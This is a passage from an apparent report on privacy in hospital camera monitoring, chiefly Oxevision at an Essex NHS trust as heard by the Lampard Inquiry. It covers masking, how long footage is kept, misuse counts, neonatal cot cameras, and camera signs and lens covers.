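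An attacker may, however, be able to identify someone without reconstructing the face, by blurring photographs of the likely people with the same filter and seeing which one best matches the footage. On a ward, the list of likely people is short. Video also reveals more than a still picture. Emberger and colleagues found staff much easier to identify once the blurred frames moved.

Sivangi and colleagues warn that blurring and pixelation offer no formal guarantee of privacy and can still be attacked. Neither they nor the Zurich and Stanford teams reported how often an attacker would succeed against their masked pictures. Chou and colleagues judged by eye that nobody could identify a person in a 14-by-14 frame. Their results show how much masking reduces accuracy but don't measure how well it protects privacy.

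Stick figures may still reveal who a patient is, because joint positions preserve body proportions and the rhythm of movement, and gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. An attacker would need an earlier recording of the patient walking, preferably from a similar angle. Many patients hardly walk, and a drip stand or a painful hip changes the gait of those who do. The risk is therefore probably greatest for mobile patients who stay for weeks, such as those on psychiatric wards, because an attacker could use one day's stick figures to identify them the next.

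Such an attack is usually unnecessary. Staff know who sleeps in room 4, so they can identify a stick figure that gets out of bed there at 3 a.m. An outsider with the file and the ward's bed list could do so just as easily. Removing the room number and time would protect the patient better than a stronger blur, but an alert without a room number is useless to a nurse. A hospital can also identify staff from the rota, even when the video hides their faces.

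### Pain and delirium need the face

Masking conflicts most with research on recognising pain and delirium. The facial movements that the Florida software classified as pain are a few millimetres long, and a blur that averages across several centimetres erases them. A silhouette or stick figure contains no facial expression. Sivangi and colleagues argue more generally that anonymising patients by removing the face can preserve joint positions while destroying the signs that clinicians need to assess stress.

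Software could still use joint positions to measure two of the differences that the Florida team found in delirious patients: less head movement and more visits at night. But neither sign is specific to delirium, because sedated patients also move little and patients who are deteriorating for any reason get more visits at night.

Local processing is a compromise in which staff receive a score and a masked picture but never see the face. This works only if staff trust the score, because a nurse who receives a pain alert with a blurred picture can't check it without going to the bedside. The patient probably needs that visit anyway. Protecting privacy is harder while building the software, because someone first has to label clear images of faces. The score is also sensitive health information, however well the picture is masked.

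### Fifteen seconds of clear video

Many systems that mask video also let staff remove the mask. Oxevision does this when staff take pulse and breathing readings. Laura Cozens of Oxehealth described the steps to the Lampard Inquiry (*Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025*, 2025). A member of staff selects a room on a wall monitor or tablet and sees up to 15 seconds of live clear video. The software prompts them to say whether the person is still, then freezes the picture and marks in blue the places it will measure. Staff check that the marks are on the person, because an object such as an air mattress that rises and falls can look like a breathing chest. If the marks are in the right place, the software gives a reading with the date and time.

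Cozens said staff need the clear view to confirm that the right patient is in the room, because the reading may go into a medical record, and to see whether the patient is lying still. Oxevision also calculates average pulse and breathing rates over five-minute periods in the background, without anyone watching. Cozens said that these averages are not medical grade, and agreed that the background function can't tell whether a person alone in the room is the patient.

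Staff see a clear picture during routine checks, but not when an alert signals a possible emergency. If a patient spends too long in the bathroom or near the door, staff can open a view of up to 15 seconds in which the whole person is pixelated. Cozens acknowledged that several customers had said a clear view would be better for alerts, and said the company had chosen the blurred one "with privacy in mind".

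The case for the clear view also depends on whether the nurse checks from the office or the bedroom door. Cozens described remote checks at night as a benefit for suitable patients. But Zephan Trent, the Essex trust's executive director for digital services, testified a day later that the trust doesn't accept a check from the nurses' office as a complete observation. The Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) records him saying that staff must go to the bedroom door even at night. A nurse at the door can often see who is in the bed and whether they are still. The camera helps most when the room is too dark for that, since it works in infrared.

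### What the inquiry heard about misuse

The Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust's *Oxehealth Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2023), which the supplier wrote as a template for the trust, said that clinicians "will not be able to use the video feed as CCTV". Trent's evidence contradicted this. Staff can repeat the steps as often as they like, with a short pause between views, and he accepted that the system has no control to prevent this. The trust relies instead on policy, training and professional standards.

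Oxehealth sends the trust regular reports on how often staff on each ward open the clear view and how often they get a reading. According to a July 2024 report, staff on Ardleigh Ward, an 18-bed acute ward for women, had opened it 35,665 times in a month and obtained 9,413 readings. They opened it about 65 times per bed per day and got a reading roughly one time in four. Cherrydown Ward had a higher success rate, with about 4,200 readings from 10,000 attempts, but the inquiry's counsel pointed out that every ward had a gap between attempts and readings.

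On 28 June, the busiest day of the month, staff on Ardleigh opened the view 2,219 times, or 123 times per bed. Between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. they opened it 1,676 times, about once every eight minutes for each bed. If every view lasted the full 15 seconds, staff watched more than nine hours of clear video that day.

These numbers don't prove misuse, because a high count can have ordinary explanations. A reading fails if the patient moves or a second person is in the room, and staff then have to try again. Patients on intermittent observation also need at least four checks an hour, or 96 a day. The daytime peak is harder to explain, because the main argument for remote readings is that they let patients sleep. Trent said he couldn't tell from the report what had caused the gap, and didn't know whether anyone at the trust had analysed it in detail. He agreed that misuse was possible, which BBC News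 reported under the headline *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*.

Stop Oxevision raised a more serious possibility. The campaign said that nothing could prevent staff from "maliciously" watching patients in private moments, according to Pharmacy Business in *NHS Trust concedes monitoring system may have been misused*. (The article also says that alerts bring up clear video, but Cozens and Trent both testified that it is blurred.)

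The trust responded by tightening its policy, which since 7 May 2025 has explicitly barred staff from using the system for extra observations and required them to document any they take. This relies on staff to report their own violations. Counts per ward can show that something is unusual, but not who watched or why. The supplier's document describes an audit trail of which staff add to or change patients' health records, but it doesn't cover viewing by trust staff. A stronger safeguard would record the name of everyone who opens the clear view, require a reason after a few failed attempts, and lock the function when the count gets too high.

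Blurred video can be misused as well. Under the trust's policy, staff may reset an alert only after checking the patient in person. On Ardleigh Ward, which had between 159 and 269 alerts a day, staff reset 59% to 86% of them within 15 seconds. Some staff may already have been next to the room, but 15 seconds is very little time for a visit. When staff reset an alert after only glancing at a blurred figure, the blurring protects the patient's privacy, but the patient misses the required check.

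### Whether masked video is still personal data

Under UK and European law, personal data is information about a living person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. If masked video falls outside that definition, the patient has no legal right to see it or object to its use, and a company can use it to develop products.

Oxehealth's document usually classifies blurred video, and the measurements its software derives from the picture, as non-personal. The data becomes personal if the company has access to the clear video of the same scene, or if the data is linked to a patient's health record. The second exception applied in Essex because the trust had bought Oxevision Observations, a module that assigns named patients to bedrooms. While that link exists, the document treats all of the blurred video as personal data. Two years later Cozens told the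 inquiry that the blurred view was "not personally identifiable data" because the person is pixelated. That may be true of the picture alone, but it doesn't match her company's legal classification for this trust.

The first exception may apply more widely than the document suggests. Each hospital's local server holds recent clear video for a short time, and Oxehealth can remotely mark clips to be kept when the trust asks it to investigate a fault or an incident. If the ability to reach the clear video counts as access, the blurred copy is personal data for at least as long as the clear one exists. The company limits who can connect and logs their connections, but hospitals need to check such arrangements themselves. Oxford Health told the Lampard Inquiry that it suspended Oxevision entirely during its pilot until the supplier gave assurances about governance and security.

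Under the document's rules, blurred video counts as non-personal once the linked patient record has been deleted. Oxehealth may then use it to improve its system in general, not only to fix problems in that room. The company may also blur a clear clip after resolving a fault and keep it for testing, so blurring allows secondary use as well as limiting exposure.

Deleting the company's copy of the patient record probably does not make the video anonymous for everyone. The trust owns the blurred video, according to the document, and its own records still show who slept in which room. If a file keeps its room and date, the trust can identify the patient. The clip could then be anonymous to an engineer at the company but still be personal data for the trust.

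## What "no stored video" means in practice

A hospital may promise "no stored video" because it deletes every picture within a second, or because it keeps clear video on a server for only a day, even if it also keeps a blurred copy in the cloud for two years. What a thief, an investigator or a software developer could later see depends on which copies the hospital keeps and for how long.

Research usually needs some stored video. Davoudi and colleagues kept theirs for labelling, though they thought a working version could store none. They captured about 33.9 million frames with a visible face, or roughly 630 hours at 15 frames a second, but labelled only about 141,000 frames, or 2.6 hours. They needed the rest mainly because they analysed the video only after each patient's discharge. Live analysis removes that need, but once a frame is discarded, nobody can check whether the software read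 it correctly.

### What can remain after the picture is gone

Every system holds pictures for a moment while the software works on them. Han and Wu's StickFigure camera keeps each one for about a tenth of a second in working memory, which empties when the power goes off. On a larger computer, traces of the pictures can last longer. When memory fills up, the operating system can move part of its contents to disk, and a program that crashes can leave behind a file with the data it was handling. An engineer can turn both functions off but has to remember to do so.

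A rolling buffer stores video for a limited time. The software writes video into a fixed amount of space and replaces the oldest video when the space is full. On a solid-state drive, the old video may survive a little longer, because the drive writes new data to fresh cells and clears the old ones later. If the system encrypts each stretch of video with its own key and destroys that key when the stretch expires, nobody can read what is left.

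A clip is a stretch of video that staff or software saves from the buffer, usually after a fall, an alert or a complaint. Clips take up little space but tend to show patients at their worst moments, such as an injury or a struggle with staff.

Hospitals and suppliers often keep masked copies longer than clear ones because they regard the masked ones as safe. The Zurich unit stores only blurred video, and LookDeep's bedside device stores an anonymised frame at regular intervals.

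Alert logs contain no images, but they can record a patient's days in detail. At the rate of alerts on Ardleigh Ward in Essex, two years of logs would hold between 116,000 and 196,000 entries about when patients lingered in the bathroom or stood by the door. A system that recognises the patient's face also keeps a face template while it monitors the patient, even if it stores no video.

Training footage tends to be kept the longest. Developers want to test each new version of a model on the same frames as the previous one, so the frames stay useful for as long as the product exists.

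### Oxevision at the Essex trust

The data protection impact assessment for Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, dated August 2023, covers nearly all of these kinds of storage. Oxehealth scattered the retention rules over several sections. Together they come to this:

| What the system keeps | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Clear video in the rolling buffer | Server on the hospital site | 24 hours |
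| Clear clips for investigating a fault | Hospital site, then Oxehealth's own building | As long as the investigation takes |
| Clear clips for a serious incident | Hospital site, then the trust | Oxehealth deletes its copy once the trust signs for the clip |
| Blurred versions of fault clips | Oxehealth | Until the contract ends, Oxehealth no longer needs them or the trust orders deletion |
| Blurred video, measurements and alerts | Cloud servers in the UK | Up to two years |
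| Patients' names and observations | Server on the hospital site, with a cloud backup | 28 days after the patient leaves, plus 30 days in the backup |
| Pictures of empty rooms | Oxehealth | Up to the lifetime of the system |

The software automatically overwrites the buffer within 24 hours. Fault clips have no maximum retention period. Oxehealth stamps each file with a date and time and reviews what it holds, but it could keep a patient's clear video for months if a fault is difficult to resolve.

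Saving a clip begins with a request or an instruction from the trust. An Oxehealth engineer then connects remotely and marks the stretch of video so that the buffer doesn't overwrite it. If the company needs to examine a fault, an employee copies the clip to an encrypted portable drive, carries the drive to Oxehealth's building, moves the clip to a server there and runs a program to delete it from the drive. If the trust wants the clip for its own investigation, an employee hands it over on an encrypted USB stick.

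Oxehealth has agreed to mark clips only on the trust's instruction. The company describes personal logins, logged connections and regular audits of staff access, but no technical control that would stop an engineer from marking a clip without the trust's approval. Accounts also differ on who decides what is clipped. Williamson reported that trust staff can have video clipped at their discretion, whereas according to the assessment, Oxehealth clips it on request. Both could be true if staff can ask whenever they like. A hospital should establish who decides before it tells patients that clear video disappears after a day.

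The assessment puts "24 hours" in square brackets throughout, which suggests that the supplier's template leaves the figure for each trust to fill in. Other trusts may therefore use a different figure from Essex.

The assessment also doesn't cover what the trust's own staff do with the data. That is in a separate document, DPIA178, which Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust reviewed in May 2024. A patient who wanted to know about every copy of a clip would need both documents and the trust's rules for investigation files.

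The trust also released an earlier assessment, dated 30 August 2019. It is unclear from accounts since 2023 whether the 24-hour period has changed. In August 2025 the care regulator's guide, CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, listed recording clips of up to 15 seconds among the functions of such systems. It didn't mention a buffer, so anyone who relied on it could have concluded that no longer recordings existed.

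Two months later, Oxehealth accepted at the Lampard Inquiry that its cameras record patients around the clock. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called this the first such admission and wrote that many patients never learn of the recording. At least two years earlier, Oxehealth had described the buffer to the Essex trust in a document marked confidential.

The largest change in Essex since then is to when the system runs. Stop Oxevision reported that after the ombudsman's ruling in 2026, the trust considered pausing Oxevision but kept it, with new controls and a rule that it stays off until a patient agrees. If "off" means the camera stops sending pictures to the server, there is no buffer for patients who haven't agreed. If it only means staff can't open the view or receive alerts, the server may still be recording.

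### How much footage is at risk

The amount of video a single theft could expose is the number of rooms multiplied by the retention period. A system covering 20 rooms holds 480 room-hours of video with a 24-hour buffer and 14,400 with 30-day retention.

The number of people in the footage grows more slowly, because some patients stay for much of the period. On a full ward where patients stay an average of L days, the number who appear in R days of video is about

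rooms × (1 + R/L).

| Retention | Room-hours for 20 rooms | Patients, if they stay 5 days | Patients, if they stay 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 480 | 24 | 21 |
| 30 days | 14,400 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 years | 350,400 | 2,940 | 507 |

Longer retention therefore harms patients differently on different wards. On a general ward with five-day stays, keeping data for 30 days instead of one exposes almost six times as many people. On a psychiatric ward with 30-day stays, it exposes only about twice as many, but a thief gets weeks of each person's stay instead of a day. The two-year row matches Oxehealth's limit for blurred video, so the largest store also has the least detail.

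These figures apply to a thief who copies the server once and leaves. An intruder who stays for 30 days and copies the buffer every night collects about as much video as a 30-day archive would have held. A short buffer protects patients well only if the hospital notices break-ins quickly.

Saved clips need to be counted separately from the buffer. If a ward saved one 15-minute clip every day and kept each for a year, it would hold about 91 hours of clips, less than a fifth of the footage in the buffer. But the clips would mostly show emergencies, while the buffer mostly shows people sleeping or sitting.

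### Leaks and unexpected uses

The best-known leaks of hospital footage came from ordinary security cameras. In March 2021 Bloomberg News reported that hackers had obtained an administrator's login at Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected cameras, and could watch video from about 150,000 of its customers' cameras. One video from Halifax Health, a Florida hospital, appeared to show staff pinning a man to a bed. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Verkada in 2024 and noted that the exposed cameras included some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics.

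In February 2025, videos of women undergoing examinations at a maternity hospital in Rajkot, India, appeared on YouTube and Telegram. The hospital said hackers had got into its camera system, and police arrested several people.

Storing video for less time would have only partly helped in these cases. The Verkada hackers could watch live, so a hospital that stored nothing would still have exposed its patients while the hackers were connected. Retention policies also have no effect on copies that have already reached Telegram.

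For Oxevision, secondary use of footage is better documented than theft. Williamson reported that London South Bank University and Oxehealth had used footage from patients' bedrooms for a study of self-harm without the patients' knowledge or consent. After Stop Oxevision complained, the Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of NHS research, withdrew its approval because blurring had not made the footage anonymous.

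The Essex assessment would not clearly have prevented such a study. Oxehealth ruled out using clear video for research, marketing or publicity, but did not rule out these uses for blurred video, which it may use to improve the system. A study of self-harm might count as either improvement or research, depending on who decides.

Senior staff can also misjudge what their cameras hold. Oxford Health's chief medical officer told the trust's board that the resolution was "exceptionally low so there were no issues with privacy being breached", according to minutes that Williamson quoted. Yet Oxehealth justifies the clear view partly because it lets staff confirm who is in the room, and a thief who knows the patient could recognise them from the same picture.

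### Reasons to keep some video

Without stored video, an investigator who wants to know how a patient fell or who started a fight usually has only written notes and the memories of people who may have something to hide. Video is especially valuable when a patient alleges abuse, because staff may otherwise believe a colleague over someone with a history of psychosis. CQC's exception for abuse allegations covers this use.

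A 24-hour buffer is a poor way to preserve evidence of abuse. A frightened patient may say nothing for days, and by then the software has overwritten the video. Even a patient who complains at once depends on the trust, which employs the person accused, to request the clip. Patients have a legal right to a copy of recordings that identify them, but a hospital normally has a month to respond. If a hospital keeps a buffer because of possible abuse, someone independent of the ward, such as a patient advocate, should be able to order that a clip be saved.

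Longer retention would give patients more time to complain, but it would also keep more video of everyone else on the ward. Over 30 days, a 20-room ward would store 14,400 room-hours to preserve perhaps a few minutes of evidence. That would move closer to the general surveillance that CQC tells providers to avoid. A three-day buffer would cover many delayed complaints while holding a tenth as much video as a 30-day archive.

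Developers and hospitals also need footage to find the software's mistakes, but far less than they might expect. If software classifies posture correctly about 95% of the time, a hospital needs roughly 460 frames to measure that accuracy to within two percentage points. The frames must come from many patients and different hours, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A hospital could collect them over a few weeks with patients' agreement, have staff label them and then delete them. It could also avoid storing pictures by having nurses note a patient's posture at random times and comparing their notes with the software's log.

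Random frames would almost never catch a fall, because a 20-bed ward usually has only one every 10 to 17 days. If the software saved only the moments it recognised as falls, it would save no evidence of those it missed. A rolling buffer solves this problem, since a nurse who finds a patient on the floor can have the last hour saved even if no alert sounded. This is the strongest technical argument for keeping a day of clear video. Finding the cause takes a clip of a few minutes, which the hospital can delete afterwards.

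### Cameras over neonatal cots

The government is planning cameras in England for patients who can't speak, and hasn't decided whether they will record. It set up the Thirlwall Inquiry in 2023 after a jury convicted Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others. The inquiry examined how the hospital and its regulators had responded, and did not review the convictions, as the Health Secretary told Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026).

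The first recommendation in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* is that every cot and incubator in every neonatal unit should have a camera that streams live video, so that parents can watch their baby remotely at any time. Lady Justice Thirlwall asked NHS England to publish a roadmap by 31 March 2027. The recommendation doesn't mention recording.

Her next recommendation is that, until hospitals control access to insulin with biometric checks, they point cameras at the places where they store it and keep the recordings for at least 28 days. Those cameras would film fridges and cupboards, so recording would intrude little on patients' privacy. The cot cameras, however, would film babies being washed, examined and resuscitated, and mothers breastfeeding.

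The government's response on 15 September 2026 broadened the purpose. Ministers announced urgent work on plans for "CCTV, including 'cot cams'", to improve safety and reassure parents (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations*, 2026). They promised a full response after studying the report.

The choice of words matters because the NHS has treated the two kinds of camera separately. *Third Witness Statement of Duncan Burton* (Burton, 2025), evidence to the inquiry from England's chief nursing officer, distinguishes CCTV, which hospitals use to control who enters a unit, from "live-access monitoring" for parents. A survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found no NHS trust with CCTV inside its neonatal units. Three trusts said they had used some form of live access, though they may not all have meant the same thing by it.

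The trials Burton knew of aimed to improve parents' experience, and none tested the cameras as a safety measure. At University College London Hospitals, an 18-month pilot that began in 2020 let parents watch their baby's cot for two hours a day. Parents felt reassured and closer to their babies. Nurses' workload didn't increase, but they changed how they handled the babies and worried about who was watching. The pilot ended because the equipment was hard to maintain, and in March 2025 NHS England saw no need for another.

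Two hours is about 8% of a day. Access at any time would deter deliberate harm better, since staff could never be sure that nobody was watching. But parents would notice harm on a live stream only if they happened to be looking and understood what they saw. Detecting a pattern across several babies' collapses would require recordings. If ministers want cot cameras mainly for safety, they will face pressure to store the video. A 20-cot unit that kept video for 28 days, as with the insulin cameras, would hold 13,440 hours of it.

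In *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case*, a special report for the magazine Private Eye, Hammond noted that such footage could give both sides evidence in negligence cases. He objected that storing it would be expensive and legally complex, that patients might not consent and that trade unions might resist. He also expected a culture of surveillance to make the NHS a less attractive employer.

Cot cameras are meant to send clear video out of the hospital, so even without recording, they lack a protection that local processing offers. Any parent can also record the stream on a phone, and if a neighbouring cot is in view, the recording will include someone else's baby.

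### How a hospital can check the claim

A hospital that buys a camera system should start with the contract, because an inspector needs a written standard to check the system against. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) tells even sports clubs with security cameras to write down how long they keep footage and how they delete it, and to sign a data processing agreement with any outside provider. A hospital needs the same written terms for each copy in the table above. The contract should also name the people who can order a clip, set a maximum period for fault investigations, and require notice before a software update changes what the system stores.

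Network tests show whether video leaves the building. A technician can measure all the data the device sends over several days, including at night, when systems often upload, and during one of the supplier's maintenance sessions. Video stands out by its volume even when it is encrypted. At 4 megabits a second, a 15-minute clip is about 450 megabytes, more than a whole day of joint-position data. The test is less useful for a system like Oxevision, which is designed to send blurred video to the cloud, because the volume of traffic can't prove that the video is blurred. To check that, the technician has to see the files before encryption.

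A network test also can't detect video that stays on a disk inside the hospital. One simple check is to monitor the system's disk use. At the same illustrative rate, a 24-hour buffer for 20 rooms needs about 0.9 terabytes, and disk use should level off after the first day. If it continues to grow, the system is storing something beyond the buffer.

The hospital can also make a test recording. A staff member stands in an empty bedroom with a card that shows the date and time. An hour later, the hospital asks the supplier for the clip to confirm that the system records as described. A day after the buffer should have overwritten the rest of the scene, an independent technician copies the disk and searches it for frames outside the saved clip. The supplier has to cooperate, because Oxevision encrypts the video and stores it in a format that publicly available software can't open. This helps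 protect the video from thieves, but it also means the hospital can't inspect its own server without help from the company it is checking.

If a system supposedly holds pictures only in working memory, the technician can test this by cutting the power during filming, then removing any storage and searching it. If the device has a disk or memory card with room for hours of video, the hospital should ask what the storage is for.

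Audits catch clips that tests miss. Twice a year, Oxehealth sends the Essex trust a report on how much clear video it has collected, why, and how long the video is kept. The trust can check each entry against its own staff's written requests and ask about any that has no request. But Oxehealth compiles the report itself, and a clip saved the day after one report may not appear for six months. An automatic message to the trust's data protection officer whenever anyone marks a clip would remove that delay.

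Oxehealth has outside specialists regularly attack its systems to look for weaknesses, and outside auditors review its certifications every year. These checks make a break-in less likely, but they don't establish that the software deletes video on time unless the hospital asks the auditor to test that.

Patients and campaigners can check some of this themselves, because English NHS trusts must answer freedom of information requests. In *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2024), North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust replied within a month to a request for every assessment of Oxehealth's technology and the dates each was revised. The Lampard Inquiry has published the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys trust's assessment of Oxevision, along with its service agreement and a separate assessment for a sleep-monitoring module. When comparing such documents, it helps to look for modules that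 a trust added later, since each may store something new.

Under the Essex assessment, Oxehealth may delete blurred video when a trust's Oxevision contract ends but doesn't promise to, so it could keep the video until the two-year limit, even after the trust has removed its cameras. The trust can order deletion, and should ask for written confirmation that covers the cloud servers, the backups and any blurred clips the company kept for testing.

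## Signs, lens covers and camera lights

Patients can see a sign, a light or a lens cover from their beds, but they can't check whether the hospital blurs its video or deletes it on time. They learn from a sign that there is a camera and what the hospital uses it for. A light can show that the camera has power or is filming, but not who is watching. Only a closed, opaque cover proves that the camera can't film them. Signs, lights and covers mainly reduce patients' distress and loss of control. A cover also keeps the camera from filming a patient's exposed body if someone closes it in time.

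### What a sign has to contain

CQC's August 2025 guide, which applies only to psychiatric wards, requires providers to make patients and staff aware of the cameras. It suggests signs that show where the cameras are, including on the cameras themselves if appropriate. Signs must be clear, visible and readable, and must identify the person in charge and give contact details, such as a phone number or email address. The guide doesn't list the camera's purpose or how long footage is kept among the things a sign must contain.

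*Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asks for two layers of information: a sign and a full notice. The sign gives the purpose of the filming, the organisation responsible, people's rights and whatever will affect them most, and points to the notice. The notice contains everything the EU's data protection regulation requires, including the legal basis, who receives the data and the right to complain to a regulator. People must be able to read the notice on paper as well as online, and without entering the filmed area.

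The EDPB also wants the sign to mention anything that could surprise people, such as storage or the transfer of video to another company. If the sign mentions neither, people should be able to trust that the camera only shows live pictures. By that standard, an Oxevision poster that left out the 24-hour rolling buffer would mislead patients even if everything on it were true. The EDPB's guidelines don't bind English hospitals, since the UK has left the EU, but the test is still useful.

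Signs should be at about eye level, where people can see them before they enter the filmed area. The EDPB doesn't require a sign to reveal the camera's position if it is clear which area is being filmed. The UK regulator suggests putting prominent signs before the camera's field of view and more signs inside it, according to a summary by Davis, a lawyer at the firm DWF.

Rules on camera signs suit shops better than hospitals. The European Data Protection Board wants people to know which area a camera covers so that they can avoid it or change their behaviour. A patient who arrives on a trolley can do neither, so a sign on the door mostly informs visitors and staff. The patient needs an explanation in person, and may also have to consent.

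Ireland is introducing requirements that go beyond signs. *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026) describes a code from the country's Mental Health Commission and guidance from its Data Protection Commission. Services will have to declare where they use cameras and why, and review all the technology they already have. If services publish these declarations, families could check for cameras before a relative moves in.

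### A model notice

The first notice could read as follows for a fall-detection system that analyses live video without keeping any of it. The hospital would fill in the parts in italics.

> **A camera is filming this room, including in the dark**
>
> Software checks the video for signs that the patient may fall, and alerts a nurse. Nurses can also watch the live video.
>
> We do not save any video or send it outside the hospital. We keep a written list of alerts for *number* days.
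>
> You can ask any member of staff to stop the filming or cover the lens.
>
> *Name of hospital* runs this camera. The person in charge is *name, phone number, email*. Our data protection officer is *name, phone number*.
>
> You can ask to see the information we hold about you, object to our using it, or ask us to delete it.
>
> Full details are available on paper at *place outside the room* or online at *address*.

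The sentence "We do not save any video" is true only if the system keeps no buffer, clips or masked copies, so a hospital with LookDeep's device couldn't use that sentence. The notice also lists alerts because a patient who reads the sentence may assume that the hospital keeps nothing. A hospital should post the notice both at the door and where the patient can read it from the bed.

### Which signals depend on software

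Whoever controls a camera's software may also control the signals that are supposed to show what the camera is doing. The table ranks four signals by how much they require people to trust the software, from least to most.

| Signal | What it can show | Trust in software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque cover, moved by hand | The lens can't film anything | None | Someone has to remember to close and reopen it |
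| Camera turned to the wall by hand | The lens points away from the patient | None, if the camera has no motor | A wide lens or a mirror may still catch the bed |
| Light on the sensor's power circuit | The sensor has power | Very little, if the wiring is sound | It doesn't show who is watching or whether the system is recording |
| Icon drawn by software | Anything the software can report, such as a nurse viewing the room | Complete | Anyone who controls the software can remove it |

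People trust a cover because they know from everyday experience that an opaque object blocks the view, and no remote attacker can move it. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the tape many people put over laptop cameras. Its argument applies to devices that people own and attackers who aren't in the room. On a ward, the hospital owns the camera, and a nurse can slide the cover open while the patient sleeps. A cover therefore protects better against hackers and the supplier than against staff.

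A closed lens cover or a camera turned away from the patient is a weaker signal when a motor controls it. *PrivacEye* (2018) describes a head-worn camera with a shutter that opens and closes like an eyelid. Unlike a camera light, which can be switched off during recording, a closed shutter can't be faked, but the software that closes it can also open it again. Software can also turn a motorized camera back toward the patient. The camera must also turn far enough. The Florida intensive care camera had a 90-degree diagonal view, so turning it 30 degrees away from the bed would have left the bed in the picture.

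A camera light's reliability depends on its wiring, which patients can't inspect. Most laptop webcam lights share a connection with the camera and come on with it, but software controls some of them. On older MacBooks, researchers altered the webcam's built-in software so that it filmed with the light off.

Even so, a power light would show psychiatric patients whether a camera is on, which many can't find out for themselves. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2024) disclosed that it had cameras in bedrooms on two adult wards and had never used them. Patients couldn't have known that from looking at an unlit camera. A power light would also show that a system is still on when staff call it "off" but have only closed the viewing screen.

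A power light is less useful when the camera runs all night, because it stays on whether or not anyone is looking. The system would need a software-controlled signal to tell patients when a nurse opens Oxevision's 15-second clear view, and patients would have to trust that signal more than a power light.

### Whether people notice and understand

The best measurements of whether people notice camera lights come from laptops. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues invited 98 people to a laboratory without telling them the study's real purpose. The webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on while participants read, wrote, played a game or watched a video, and again while they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop.

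When asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 27.6% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam during the computer task, and none did for the paper task. When they chose from a list of events, 44.9% said that a light had come on during the computer task and 5.1% during the paper task. The recordings support these figures. Among participants with usable video, 48.9% looked at the camera during the first task and 4.3% during the second.

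The paper task is closer to life on a ward, where patients eat, talk or sleep without facing the camera. A light that stays on for days is easier to notice than one that is on for ten seconds, but people may stop paying attention to it.

Of the 44 people who reported noticing the webcam's light during the computer task, 20 didn't also report that the webcam was recording. Portnoff and colleagues add that some may not have realised they could choose more than one answer.

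In a second experiment with 81 people, 44 were also shown a red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked and then shrank into a corner. During the computer task, 93.2% of them noticed it, compared with 40.5% of those who had only the light. During the paper task, the figures were 59.1% and 5.4%. But only 25.0% of the people shown the symbol said that the webcam had begun recording during the computer task, compared with 37.8% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Some people remembered only red arrows or shapes. The larger signal was much easier to notice but no easier to understand, so a hospital should put words next to any symbol it uses.

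Studies of camera glasses have had similar results. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the small recording lights are hard to see in bright places and that people who don't know the product don't understand them. People who face away, are distracted or have poor sight also miss them. The paper also reports a survey in China of 232 current or potential wearers and 293 people whom the glasses might film. Between 65% and 90% of those who might be filmed said they would take some defensive action in sensitive settings.

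People trust lens covers more than camera lights. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites a study whose participants strongly preferred physical shutters, because seeing the lens blocked reassured them that nobody was filming. The people interviewed for PrivacEye also valued its shutter. None of these studies included hospital patients, who are often too ill to inspect a camera and have less power to object to it.

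### How the signals fail on a ward

Patients who undress with the lights off may not expect an infrared camera to work in the dark. Some infrared lamps give off a faint red glow that patients can easily misread. Oxford Health warns them that the glow from Oxevision's sensor "is not a sign" that staff are looking into the room. The glow stays the same whether or not staff are watching the screen.

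Some plastics that look black let infrared light through, so a lens cover made from them may not block an infrared camera. A hospital can test a cover by closing it in a dark room and checking that the live picture shows nothing. Covers don't block sound. Many of the American fall cameras have a two-way speaker, and a patient who sees a closed cover may wrongly assume that nobody can hear.

People also forget to move covers. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 users and found that 61.5% sometimes forgot to put the cover back after using their webcam. The team designed a thin film that the user opens and that closes by itself when the webcam isn't in use. They showed a video of the prototype to 20 people who already used covers, which tested their opinions but not daily use. The design wouldn't transfer easily to a hospital, because a fall camera is always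 in use and the film would never close by itself.

Staff may forget to close a lens cover, so that the camera films a patient being washed, or forget to reopen it, so that the patient loses the fall alerts while the nurses believe the camera is working. If staff on a 20-bed ward closed each cover twice a day for washing and forgot to reopen it one time in 20, two patients a day would go unmonitored until somebody noticed. The Florida team gave no figures for how often staff used its sliding cover or left it closed. Software could detect a black picture and remind a nurse to reopen the cover, which would be safer than a timer that might open it while the patient is still undressed.

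Signs fail most often for the patients whom researchers most want to film. More than half of the patients in the Florida study were delirious on at least one day. Davoudi and colleagues suggested that delirium may have affected patients' sight and hearing, though they were explaining why patients didn't report more noise. A patient may also not have their glasses, or may read a sign and forget it an hour later. Staff need to explain the cameras again when the patient's mind is clearer.

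A camera's position can also make its light hard to see. NSUN's *Surveillance is not 'safety'*, a former patient's account, describes Oxevision as a white framed box high on the wall, often above the bed. Someone lying under it would have to turn and look up to see any signal on it.

### What the leaflets told patients

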